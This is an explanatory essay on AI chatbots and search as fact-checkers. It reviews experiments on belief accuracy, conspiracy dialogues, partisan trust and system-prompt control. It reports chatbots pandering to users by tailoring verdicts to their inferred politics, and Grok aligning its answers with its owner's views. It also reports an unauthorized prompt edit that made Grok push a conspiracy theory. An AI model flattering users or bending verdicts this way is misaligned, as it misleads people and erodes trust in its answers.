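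These results look much better than those of the BBC news test described earlier, in which chatbots often missed a false detail that researchers had added to a question. The difference is probably due to how familiar the falsehood is. A chatbot was trained on thousands of pages about who killed Kennedy, but it may have only one article showing that a question names the wrong minister. People who ask leading questions are therefore less likely to be misled about MMR and autism than about this morning's news.

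Search engines have the same weakness, and it may be worse. In the fifth experiment by Aslett and colleagues, 77% of searches that used a false article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Some of these results were the article itself, and with it removed the figures were 57% and 18%. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in the headline, so search tends to work worst for the people who most need help.

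The search and chatbot figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers used different claims and website ratings. Nobody appears to have given search engines and chatbots the same questions, worded both sceptically and credulously, and compared the conclusions people would reach.

Wording also affects whether Google users get an AI answer. Xu and colleagues found that an AI Overview appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions but only 9.5% of other searches. So someone who types "does MMR cause autism" is more likely to get an AI Overview than someone who types "MMR autism", even though both want to know the same thing.

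### A fairer trial

In the British trial, some of the people assigned to search may also have read AI summaries, which would have made the comparison less clear. A better trial would randomly assign people to a current chatbot with web access, Google with AI Overviews, or Google without them. Researchers can hide the summaries on people's own computers, as Agarwal and Sen did with a browser extension.

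Participants should check some claims they have come across themselves and some chosen by the researchers. The researchers' claims should include true and false ones, some old and some less than two days old. Participants should be free to stop whenever they are satisfied, since most people wouldn't normally spend 18 minutes on two topics.

The trial would need to be large. The British trial would have needed about five times as many people, or roughly 5,500 across two groups, for its range of uncertainty to fit within the 0.05 that its researchers considered negligible. A third group would bring the total to more than 8,000, and separate results for new and old claims would require even more people.

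Researchers could test the effect of wording by asking a random half of each group to paste in the claim as they found it and the other half to put it in their own words. If pasting did more harm with search than with a chatbot, that would be a good reason to recommend chatbots to people who aren't confident searchers.

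## Whether people hold more accurate beliefs after asking

An accurate verdict helps only if it leaves the reader with an accurate belief. In an early experiment, ChatGPT's verdicts on false claims were mostly right, but people became no better at telling true claims from false ones.

### A checker that caught most falsehoods and didn't help

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real headlines about US politics. Half the headlines were true. Half favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. In both cases, a control group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw an answer from ChatGPT under each headline, a third could click to reveal that answer, and a fourth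 saw a fact-check written by a person.

The researchers told ChatGPT 3.5 that they had seen the headline that day and asked whether it was likely to be true.

| | Called true | Called false | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 18 | 2 |

ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines as false but only 15% of the true ones as true. The researchers suspect this is partly because the false headlines were older and so more likely to be in its training data.

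People who always saw ChatGPT's answers scored 4.5 percentage points lower on discernment than the control group, and those who could choose whether to see them scored 0.3 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. The plausible range for the group that always saw the answers runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of one, so the answers may have done some harm and are unlikely to have helped much. The fact-checks written by a person raised discernment by 18 points.

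Most of the apparent harm came from six headlines. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false fell by 12.8 points. Belief in the two false headlines to which it gave uncertain answers rose by 9.1 points, perhaps because people took "it is possible" as mild support. Weighted by the number of headlines, these two effects account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points.

More surprisingly, the 18 correct debunks didn't make up for this. But even the human fact-checks lowered belief in false headlines by only about two points. Nearly all of their benefit came from true headlines, which people became 15.6 points more likely to believe.

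People may have had more room to improve on the true headlines. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, which pools the results of many experiments, finds that people tend to be too sceptical of news, and more so when a headline comes with a picture and an opening sentence, as most of these headlines probably did.

The comparison between ChatGPT and the human fact-checks isn't entirely fair. The human checks always gave the correct verdict, began by stating it plainly and said whether the publisher was trustworthy. The researchers also collected the data for the human fact-check group a year after the rest, so participants weren't randomly assigned to see a human check or ChatGPT's answer.

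People who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answer opened it for slightly more than half the headlines. When ChatGPT had correctly labelled a headline false, belief in it was 29 points higher among those who opened the answer than among those who didn't. This gap is almost certainly a selection effect. If opening the answers had caused the differences in belief, discernment among people given the choice would have fallen by about 15 points, but it barely changed.

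More likely, people opened answers about stories they were already inclined to believe, and then kept believing them. DeVerna similarly says in PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* that people may be ignoring accurate information they chose to see. This is discouraging because people outside experiments also choose when to check.

### Better results with newer assistants

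In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand report an experiment in which 1,592 Americans saw fact-checks by AI models. Their beliefs became more accurate, by about as much on average as in earlier studies of professional fact-checking, though those studies used different claims. When people knew which model they were reading, their reaction to Grok depended on their politics.

This experiment may have gone better than the one with ChatGPT 3.5 because models have improved and the assistants on X can search for recent news. Search should help most with the true headlines that ChatGPT 3.5 couldn't confirm. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center reports that newer models with search still have trouble with fine distinctions in the PolitiFact test, but a reader who wants to know whether something happened doesn't need to distinguish between six ratings.

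Grok's verdicts are also clearer than those of ChatGPT 3.5, which gave no clear verdict on 15 of the 40 headlines. Grok rarely fails to give a verdict on a post on X, though the verdict is sometimes "mixed".

The effect of asking may also depend on which claims people check. DeVerna and colleagues showed everyone the same headlines, whether or not they wanted to check them. On X, at least one reader wondered about each post that people ask about, and a verdict can have more effect on someone who hasn't made up their mind.

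I think clear and correct verdicts on true claims explain most of the difference. The choice of headlines doesn't explain why ChatGPT's answers failed to improve discernment, because human fact-checks of the same 40 headlines did improve it. It's harder to say how much of the improvement comes from accuracy and how much from clarity, because newer assistants are both more accurate and clearer. Distrust of AI could also have contributed, since participants knew that ChatGPT had written its answers but weren't told who had written the human fact-checks.

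Other research also suggests that confirming true claims is useful. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports that AI replies tailored to each participant made their beliefs about both true and false statements more accurate. Wack and Warren cite evidence that confirming accurate content can strengthen belief in it. They also cite a four-country experiment in which people were more willing to engage with a correction framed as a confirmation than as a refutation.

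Some experiments measure what people share instead of what they believe. LSE USAPP blog's *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) reports that, among 1,450 Republicans, AI fact-checks reduced engagement with posts endorsing false statements by Donald Trump more than traditional methods did. Less engagement would slow a rumour, but people can still believe a post they decide not to share. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, people became about 10 points more willing to share false headlines that ChatGPT expressed uncertainty about, and 11 points more willing to share true ones it confirmed.

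### A thousand doubted claims

Suppose people check 1,000 claims they doubt, and half of the claims are true, as seems to be the case on X. One assistant has the same error pattern as ChatGPT 3.5 in the headline experiment. Another correctly judges 90% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones, and always gives a verdict.

| | Called true | Called false | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5's pattern, 500 true claims | 75 | 100 | 325 |
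| ChatGPT 3.5's pattern, 500 false claims | 0 | 450 | 50 |
| 90% right, 500 true claims | 450 | 50 | 0 |
| 90% right, 500 false claims | 50 | 450 | 0 |

Each assistant identifies 450 of the 500 false claims and gives 100 wrong verdicts. An audit that used only false claims would score both at 90%, even though the first assistant confirms only 75 true claims and the second confirms 450.

The headline experiment gives a rough idea of how people would respond. In the human fact-checks, calling a true headline true raised belief in it by about 16 points, and calling a false one false lowered belief by about 2. In ChatGPT's answers, calling a true headline false lowered belief by about 13 points, and being unsure about a false one raised it by about 9. I assume that an unsure answer about a true claim doesn't change belief in it, and that calling a false claim true raises belief by 13 points.

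With ChatGPT 3.5's pattern, the average changes in belief are:

true claims: (75 × 16 − 100 × 13) ÷ 500 = −0.2

false claims: (50 × 9 − 450 × 2) ÷ 500 = −0.9

change in discernment: −0.2 − (−0.9) = +0.7

With the assistant that is 90% right, they are:

true claims: (450 × 16 − 50 × 13) ÷ 500 = +13.1

false claims: (50 × 13 − 450 × 2) ÷ 500 = −0.5

change in discernment: 13.1 − (−0.5) = +13.6

The first assistant leaves people about where they started. The second helps a lot, and nearly all of the gain comes from true claims.

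A correct debunk may lower belief by more than two points when people are more inclined to believe the claim. If the drop were 16 points, discernment would rise by about 13 points with the first assistant and 26 with the second. The first would then be worth using, but the second would still be better, entirely because of how it handles true claims.

How far people can rely on a verdict of "false" also depends on the share of claims that are true, which nobody knows for private chats. When half the claims are true, the first assistant's "false" verdicts are right 82% of the time and the second's 90%. If 80% of the claims were true, those figures would fall to 53% and 69%, because the assistants would have more true claims to reject wrongly and fewer false ones to catch.

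### Conversations with people who believe conspiracy theories

The largest improvements come from longer exchanges with people who are fairly sure of something false. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories to describe a theory they believed and why. The researchers gave an AI model these reasons and a rating of how strongly the person believed the theory, then told the model to "very effectively persuade" the person out of the belief. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

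Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why this works in *Just the Facts*, changing one feature of the conversations at a time across two experiments with 2,193 people in total.

| Experiment | What participants got | Average fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First (GPT-4) | The original kind of conversation | 10.9 |
| First | A warning that the AI would try to change their mind | 9.1 |
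| First | The conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | An AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | An AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second (GPT-5.2) | The original kind of conversation | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message and no conversation | 11.8 |
| Second | A conversation about an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

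Removing evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI relied more on stories, metaphors and appeals to empathy, which were much less effective. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so some of the other features may still matter a little.

This supports Costello's view that the chatbot succeeds because it has good evidence and explains it well. After talking to it, most people were less certain of the theory but still leaned towards it. In the second experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after the original kind of conversation. Of the people who started on the "true" side of the scale, 23% ended on the "false" side, compared with 1.5% of those who had talked about something unrelated.

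Two of the variations resemble ordinary claim-checking more closely than the original conversation does, because an assistant usually tries to inform its user and many people read only one answer. The single message kept an estimated 79% of the effect (plausible range 58% to 101%). But participants had first written down their theory and the evidence for it, which gave the AI much more detail to respond to than it gets from someone who types "Is this true?" under a post.

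A bare verdict probably changes people's beliefs less than a tailored answer. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Conversations that answered each person's own claim reduced belief more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong did. Many of Grok's replies on X refer only vaguely to "reports", so they may persuade people less than the chatbots in these experiments did.

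Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in the 2024 study that the AI didn't reduce belief in conspiracies that really happened. This counts against the idea that belief in the theories fell because people grew more suspicious of everything. So does the weak result when the AI gave no evidence, because general suspicion shouldn't depend on specific facts.

### When the facts aren't in yet

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could reduce belief in conspiracy theories about very recent events. Chatbots have much less writing to draw on for these than for the moon landings or the 11 September attacks. The researchers ran one experiment 3 to 11 days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump in July 2024, and another about a week after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in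 September 2025. Their main results cover the people who suspected some kind of conspiracy, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second.

Half of the participants talked with Google's Gemini, which had instructions to use evidence to argue them out of their theory. A quarter read a list of 15 established facts about the event, and the rest debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better pets. Compared with the debate about pets, talking about their theory lowered people's belief in it by 7.0 points after the attempt on Trump and 7.5 after Kirk's death. The list of facts lowered it by only about one point.

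Little was known about the man who shot Trump, so Gemini relied less on facts than chatbots do when discussing older conspiracy theories. It more often urged patience, asked what evidence would change people's minds, and pointed out that an unanswered question isn't proof of a plot. More was known about Kirk's killer, and in that case Gemini argued much as chatbots do about older theories.

Whether this made people's beliefs more accurate is less clear than with older theories. Lower belief that the attempt on Trump was staged can reasonably count as an improvement. But the researchers also asked whether there were "hidden or undisclosed factors" behind the shooting, and belief in that also fell, by 7.6 points. Nobody had established the gunman's motive, so it was sensible to think some important facts hadn't come out.

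In 34 conversations, Gemini also wrongly said that Kirk had not been murdered, probably because its training data ended before his death. Only seven of these conversations were with people included in the main analysis, and leaving them out doesn't change the immediate results in any important way. But somebody who asks a chatbot about a recent event could easily get a similarly wrong answer.

The evidence that people apply what they learned to later events is mixed. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked with Gemini about the first attempt had about half the odds of saying that most people would never learn the truth. Talking about Kirk's death did not measurably change what people believed about a church shooting in Michigan a few weeks later. These conversations seemed to reduce belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, but the effect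 was smaller and no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who returned for the later survey.

### Election rumours

A team led by researchers at the California Institute of Technology tried warning people about false claims in advance, which psychologists call prebunking (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*). In the two weeks before the US presidential election of November 2024, the team gave 5,432 registered voters either an article written by GPT-4o or a scripted conversation with a chatbot based on the same model. Some learned why rumours about votes by non-citizens or dead people left on the electoral roll were false, while a control group got material on neutral subjects. Everyone then read two published articles that spread the rumours.

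The warnings lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, from a starting average of 4.7. About a week after the election, the difference was 0.20 points. In the control group, belief rose slightly after people read the misleading articles, so the warnings more than cancelled out that effect.

Even allowing for the shorter scale, these effects are smaller than those on conspiracy theories. Linegar and colleagues point out that they used only factual material about elections and ran their study during a heated campaign. They also tested ordinary voters, many of whom didn't believe the rumours to begin with and so had less room to change their minds.

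The warnings had an even larger effect on rumours they hadn't covered, reducing belief in them by 0.48 points. People may have learned something general about election rumours, or they may just have become more doubtful. Before the election, confidence that the national vote would be counted accurately rose by 0.16 points, which suggests people hadn't simply become more cynical. That gain was no longer detectable after the election, when confidence depended heavily on whose candidate had won.

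Articles reduced belief in the rumours about as much as chatbots did, though only 624 people were assigned to the articles, too few to reveal a small difference. This fits with the HPV vaccine trial described earlier, where written materials did at least as well as a chatbot, and with the single message that kept most of the effect on conspiracy theories. The list of facts about Trump and Kirk did badly, perhaps because it wasn't written to answer a particular person's theory. So an answer's content seems to matter more than whether it comes in a conversation. A chatbot's main advantage is that it can write a relevant answer to a claim nobody has covered yet.

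### When people ask their own questions

In the conspiracy and election experiments, the researchers decided which way the AI should argue. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) shows that people's beliefs moved in whichever direction the AI argued. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI that was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Restricting the AI to accurate information made it much less able to promote a conspiracy theory.

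Companies don't normally instruct their commercial assistants to promote conspiracy theories, but users decide what to ask. One parent might ask whether research has proved that the MMR vaccine causes autism, and another might ask for the strongest evidence that it does. A chatbot could answer the second question without saying anything false and still leave the parent more convinced that the vaccine causes autism, unless it also explained why researchers reject that evidence.

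The AI that was told to inform rather than persuade still changed people's minds, which suggests that an assistant can do so without being told to persuade. However, that AI was also told to give counterarguments. The AI Security Institute's test of a GPT-4o told to support people's opinions, described earlier, is also somewhat reassuring. In neither experiment could people bring a claim they had just seen and ask about it however they liked.

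No study appears to have measured people's beliefs before and after they asked an assistant, on their own initiative, about a claim they chose themselves. Logs don't record beliefs, and in most experiments someone else picks the claims. The conspiracy studies let people name their own theory, but recruited them for a survey and started the conversation for them. Wack and Warren note that the evidence on confirming true claims also comes largely from survey experiments, which often included true claims only as filler.

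A chatbot company or a university could fill this gap with a few thousand volunteers. Whenever volunteers asked whether a claim was true, they would first rate how likely they thought it was. A random half would see the answer immediately and then rate the claim again. The others would rate it again after a short wait, before seeing the answer, to show how much ratings change without one. Fact-checkers would later judge whether each claim was true. Asking everyone to rate the claims again a month later would show whether the effect of a quick answer about a stranger's post lasts as well as that of a conversation about a theory someone has believed for years.

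## Political trust in the checker and control by its owner

People on opposing political sides could come to trust the same AI assistant and accept its verdicts even when their own side loses. Each side could also choose a different assistant, or assistants could tell each user what that user wants to hear. Nearly all the research on this is American, and much of it concerns the platform X.

### Who asks which bot

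Republicans and Democrats on X already tend to ask different chatbots for fact-checks. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that users who ask Grok are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite is true of Perplexity. People seem to be choosing between the bots, because if X simply had more politically active Republicans, both would attract mostly Republicans. Some Democrats may avoid Grok because it belongs to Elon Musk, who has been one of Donald Trump's most prominent backers.

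But Grok's verdicts don't favor its Republican users. Republicans and Democrats are both more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots are more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

As described earlier, the two bots gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they both rated and opposite ratings to 13.6%. If we leave out the posts where they differed by less, they contradicted each other about one time in five. Wack and Warren got a similar result when they gave a Perplexity model posts that Grok had called true or false.

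The bots could contradict each other that often without any political bias. Two bots that are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently would disagree on 18% of true-or-false claims. Renault, Mosleh and Rand could look for bias by counting how often Grok sided with Republican authors and with Democratic authors on posts where the bots gave opposite verdicts.

People's reactions differ more clearly by party. In the experiment with 1,592 Americans described earlier, participants split along party lines over Grok's fact-checks when they knew that Grok had written them. Naming Perplexity didn't have this effect. On X, everyone can see which bot is replying, so Grok's name probably reduces its influence with people who dislike Musk. Perplexity may have avoided the split because it is less well known, in which case it could lose this advantage if its owners became political figures.

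Only a minority in each party trusts AI in general. YouGov (2026) found in February that 35% of Americans trust it a fair amount or a great deal, and that Republicans were more likely to do so than Democrats.

Two results from earlier sections are more encouraging. Republicans did respond to AI fact-checks of Trump in the experiment described on the LSE USAPP blog, and raters in Li and Bakker's test liked AI-written Community Notes, though those on the right were less enthusiastic.

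### Biased checkers or less accurate posts

Many conservatives think the checkers lean left. Issues & Insights (2026), an American opinion site, lists academic studies from 2023 onwards that found a left-wing bias in leading models.

The sources that assistants cite also lean left. In the PolitiFact test, DeVerna and colleagues scored each website that OpenAI's models cited on a scale from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). The most common score was about −0.3, which is also PolitiFact's score, but the leftward skew remained when the researchers removed PolitiFact. Nearly 99% of the sources counted as generally credible under NewsGuard's ratings, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center.

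These scores are based on who shares a website, so if Republicans stopped sharing a news agency's articles, its score would move left even if its reporting stayed the same. DeVerna and colleagues leave open whether the skew comes from the models, their search systems, or a real link between accuracy and political leaning among the available sources.

The same question arises about the posts on X. *@Grok Is This True?* notes that professional fact-checkers and ordinary people in earlier research also rated Republican posts as less accurate. Republicans may post more false claims, or all these judges may share a bias. The share of posts that a bot calls false can't tell us which, as this made-up example shows:

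| 1,000 posts by | Actually false | False posts caught | True posts wrongly called false | Total called false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 250 | 225 | 75 (10%) | 300 |
| Republicans, if they post more falsehoods | 400 | 360 | 60 (10%) | 420 |
| Republicans, if the bot is biased | 250 | 225 | 195 (26%) | 420 |

In both cases, the bot calls 42% of Republican posts false and 30% of Democratic ones. The cases differ in how often the bot calls true posts false. To measure that, researchers need verdicts from fact-checkers both sides accept, such as a panel with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats who don't know who wrote each post.

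Another test keeps the claim the same and changes only its supposed author. Spitale (2025) used a similar design with four models and 4,800 statements, varying the source the models were given for each statement. A version for fact-checking would attribute the same claim about crime figures to a Republican senator in half the trials and to a Democrat in the rest. If the verdict changed, the attribution would be affecting it. This test would miss a bias against the claims themselves, so researchers would need the panel as well.

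Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in persuasion research, right-leaning chatbots gave people more misinformation than left-leaning ones did. Fewer sound facts may support the right-leaning positions, or the models may have learned the left's best arguments more thoroughly than the right's.

### Measurements of political lean

Most studies of political bias in AI ask models for opinions. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, June 2026) reported a Washington Post test in which six models answered political questions in no more than 30 words. A reporter checked whether each answer made left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70% for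 DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The word limit strongly affected these results. The LessWrong forum post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* describes a repeat of the test under other conditions.

| How the models were asked | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's original test | 80% | 43% |
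| Without the 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the US should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Most Republicans wouldn't say yes, so a model that argues against such a conquest isn't showing left-wing bias.

Even without the fringe questions, AI judges still found at least a slight preference for the left in 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's. The post suggests several causes, including deference to expert consensus and the politics of the people who build the models. It also cites a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues in which training a model only to recognise true statements tended to give it a modest left-wing lean.

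Ordinary Americans notice the lean too. *AI's Political Architecture* describes a study in which Stanford researcher Andrew Hall and two colleagues showed people answers from models available by late summer 2025. On average, participants rated all the major models except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and Grok as the most left-leaning. Even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models for which Hall compares the parties' ratings.

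Grok's apparent political leaning depends heavily on the test. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a study by the company Forum AI of more than 3,100 questions. Grok's biased answers mostly tilted right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tilted left. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that Grok had moved right on one political quiz but still came out as an "establishment liberal" on another.

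None of these tests shows how often a political lean makes a verdict wrong. A model could favour abolishing the death penalty, which is a question of values, and still correctly report whether murders rose last year. The lean is more likely to affect verdicts on partly true claims, where the model has to decide how much the missing context matters.

### A different answer for each user

People who use the same assistant may get different answers to the same political question, because models adapt to whoever is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the 500 opinion-poll questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the user gave no identity, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the user began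 with "As a conservative Republican", and rose to between 85% and 93% when the user was introduced as a progressive Democrat.

The researchers also asked the models to guess who was asking when the user gave no identity. Nearly all the answers described a researcher, pollster or academic. In 75% of cases, the models also said that this person wanted the answer Democrats prefer. Part of the left-wing lean in standard tests may therefore come from models tailoring their answers to the tester. Although a model's account of its own reasons isn't reliable, its answers did change.

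*AI Pandering* (2026) studied something closer to fact-checking. AI programs played users with different politics and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok, without stating their ideology. Depending on the user's apparent views, both chatbots expressed more or less confidence in the same facts and recommended different news sources. They moved towards the user's initial opinion in 60% to 90% of conversations.

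A parent who sounds suspicious of vaccines might get a less confident answer about MMR and autism than one who doesn't, and the two could quote the same chatbot against each other. The evidence comes from conversations of several turns, often with people who held extreme views. The effect is probably weaker when someone pastes in a claim and asks only whether it is true.

Some personalisation is deliberate. Schaul reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that the company would try to make ChatGPT as neutral as possible by default, but that the solution was to let users personalise it because people disagree about what neutral means. In Hall's study, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher marks to answers they saw as unslanted than to answers that favoured their own side, which suggests that many people would prefer the neutral version. They may choose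 differently when they care about the subject and aren't being asked to grade the answer.

### Grok and "white genocide" in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about something else. This is a far-right conspiracy theory, which Musk had promoted, that the country's white people are being systematically killed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes Grok bringing it up in reply to a picture of a dog and a question about a baseball player. DW's *How trustworthy are AI fact checks?* (2025) shows it doing the same when a user asked about the television network HBO. When users complained, Grok apologised and then often returned to the subject.

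Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, blamed an "unauthorized modification" made to the bot's instructions in the early hours of that day. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke company policy. The company didn't disclose who made the change, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. AFP reports that Grok named Musk as the "most likely" culprit, but this isn't evidence that he did it, because a chatbot has no way of knowing who edited its instructions.

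xAI restored the earlier instructions and promised to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, stop employees from editing them without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's existing review process.

This was the second such case in three months. In February, someone had changed Grok's instructions to stop it naming Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. xAI removed the change and blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. But The Decoder reports that in tests in April, Grok still gave softer answers than before, even though xAI said the instructions were unchanged.

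### How one edit can change every verdict

These instructions, called a system prompt, are text that the operator places ahead of each user's message. The model processes both together before it answers. The operator can use the prompt to set the tone, tell the model which sources to rely on or dictate what it says on a subject. Changing the prompt requires no new training and affects every later conversation.

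If an operator added the line "Treat official studies of vaccine safety as unreliable" to a chatbot's instructions, a parent asking about MMR and autism could get a different answer from one who had asked an hour earlier, and neither would see why. Judging by the sample Wack and Warren collected, people sent Grok about 8,000 requests a day in early 2026 using four common phrases alone, so even a one-day change could affect thousands of answers.

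People noticed the change in May because Grok raised "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions. If it had done so only when asked about South Africa, users might have taken it for an ordinary mistake. A subtle change to a few verdicts on one subject would be much harder to detect.

Publishing system prompts helps, but users can't confirm that the published text is the one in use. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed a prompt that instructed it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison found that that instruction wasn't in xAI's published prompt history.

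Companies can also steer a model through its training, the people they hire to rate its answers, and the sources its search tool returns. Brookings describes a case from the same month in which Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and wrote, "Will fix in the morning." The version released the next day named low birth rates instead. The same methods would also work on a fact-checking verdict, although this case involved a question of opinion.

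An owner's views can also affect answers without anyone ordering it. In a statement that Willison quotes, xAI admitted that when people asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for statements by Musk or the company to align its answer with them. The company added an instruction telling Grok to rely on independent analysis.

Musk's control over Grok is limited in practice, or he hasn't used all of it. Indicator found in March 2026 that Grok still relied on Wikipedia and Reuters, both of which Musk has disparaged. Truth Social, Trump's social network, offers a chatbot that gets its answers from Perplexity. In Brookings' tests, it cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative. It still scored as liberal on both quizzes, so choosing a chatbot's sources evidently doesn't determine all its answers.

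Governments can apply pressure too. Trump signed an executive order requiring AI models bought by the federal government to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Brookings found no sign that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had moved right in response to the change of government, but a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to consider what officials will regard as neutral.

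### Safeguards at fact-checking organisations and AI companies

Fact-checkers can be biased too, especially in which claims they choose to check. But outsiders can see more of what they do. The International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles requires members to treat all sides by the same standard, list their sources, disclose their funding, explain their methods and correct errors openly. Outside assessors review whether they comply.

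An owner who wanted to reverse PolitiFact's verdicts would have to persuade or replace several editors, and readers could compare new articles with old ones. But after the May episode, X seems to have deleted many of Grok's replies, according to The Decoder. Deleting a reply hides the mistake without correcting it for people who had already read the reply.

These safeguards haven't won fact-checkers the trust of both parties. People on the right are less likely to use fact-checking sites, and AFP notes that many American conservatives accuse fact-checkers of censorship. Better disclosure would let outsiders catch an AI company changing verdicts, but it may not persuade anyone who already distrusts the owner.

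AI companies disclose much less, and their practices vary. The Verge reported in May 2025, in an article copied by TechYes as *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major companies it checked that had made their system prompts public. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published tests of political bias in their models. Hall calls these serious efforts but objects that both companies used their own models as judges. His research found that models' ratings of bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans. Brookings criticizes OpenAI for giving outsiders no way to repeat its 500-prompt test.

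An AI company could come closer to the fact-checkers' standard by keeping a public, dated record of every change to its chatbot's system prompt and having an outside auditor confirm that the record is complete. It could also post a correction under any public reply from the chatbot that turned out to be wrong.

### How to tell whether a common referee is emerging

Outsiders can do this without waiting for companies. A university could put the same few hundred claims to each major assistant every day, sometimes sounding like a Republican, sometimes like a Democrat and sometimes giving no hint of party. It should include old claims whose answers won't change, such as the one about MMR. If an assistant's verdicts on one subject suddenly changed, researchers would know within a day that its prompt, training or search results had changed. They would have to keep some of the claims secret so that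 companies couldn't prepare for them.

The same data would show whether an assistant gives people with different politics the same verdict. If it called a claim false for one user and "disputed" for another, it could not settle a disagreement between them, even if both trusted it completely.

Researchers could measure whether both parties accept AI assistants as fact-checkers by repeating the experiment from *@Grok Is This True?* each year with the assistants' names visible, using claims that favour each party. The best sign of shared acceptance would be Republicans and Democrats changing their minds by similar amounts when a verdict goes against their own side. So far, Perplexity looks closer to this standard than Grok does, although far more people on X ask Grok.

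## Whether people check the answers and keep their own skill

People can catch an assistant's mistake by opening the sources or by knowing enough to doubt the answer. Critics fear that people who rely on assistants will open sources less often and be less able to tell when an answer is doubtful.

### How often people open the sources

In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 4% of people in 27 countries and territories said they always or often click through from a chatbot's answer to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media (The Decoder, *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*).

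That heading is misleading because only 9% of the people surveyed in those places use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) gives the rates among users of each service, which are much closer together.

| | AI chatbots | Search engines | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always or often click through, everyone surveyed | 4% | 19% | 17% |
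| Always or often click through, users only | 42% | 44% | 36% |
| Click for more detail, among those who click | 51% | 59% | 60% |

How often people click through varies a lot between countries. In South Korea, 56% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often do, compared with 26% in Denmark.

Chatbots may still discourage clicking more than it appears from the 42% and 44%. People who use chatbots for news are keener on news than most, with 38% in the group the institute calls "news lovers", compared with 22% of everyone surveyed. If these keen readers open sources from a chatbot only about as often as ordinary readers do from a search engine, the same person might well click less with a chatbot.

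People who click through from chatbots are more likely to be checking the news than those who click through from other services, and The Decoder puts their share at 44%. If frequent clickers have the same reasons as other clickers, about 18% of people who use chatbots for news open sources often to verify what they read. Most chatbot users don't do this regularly. The institute calls the differences between services in people's reasons for clicking quite small, so search users probably check about as often.

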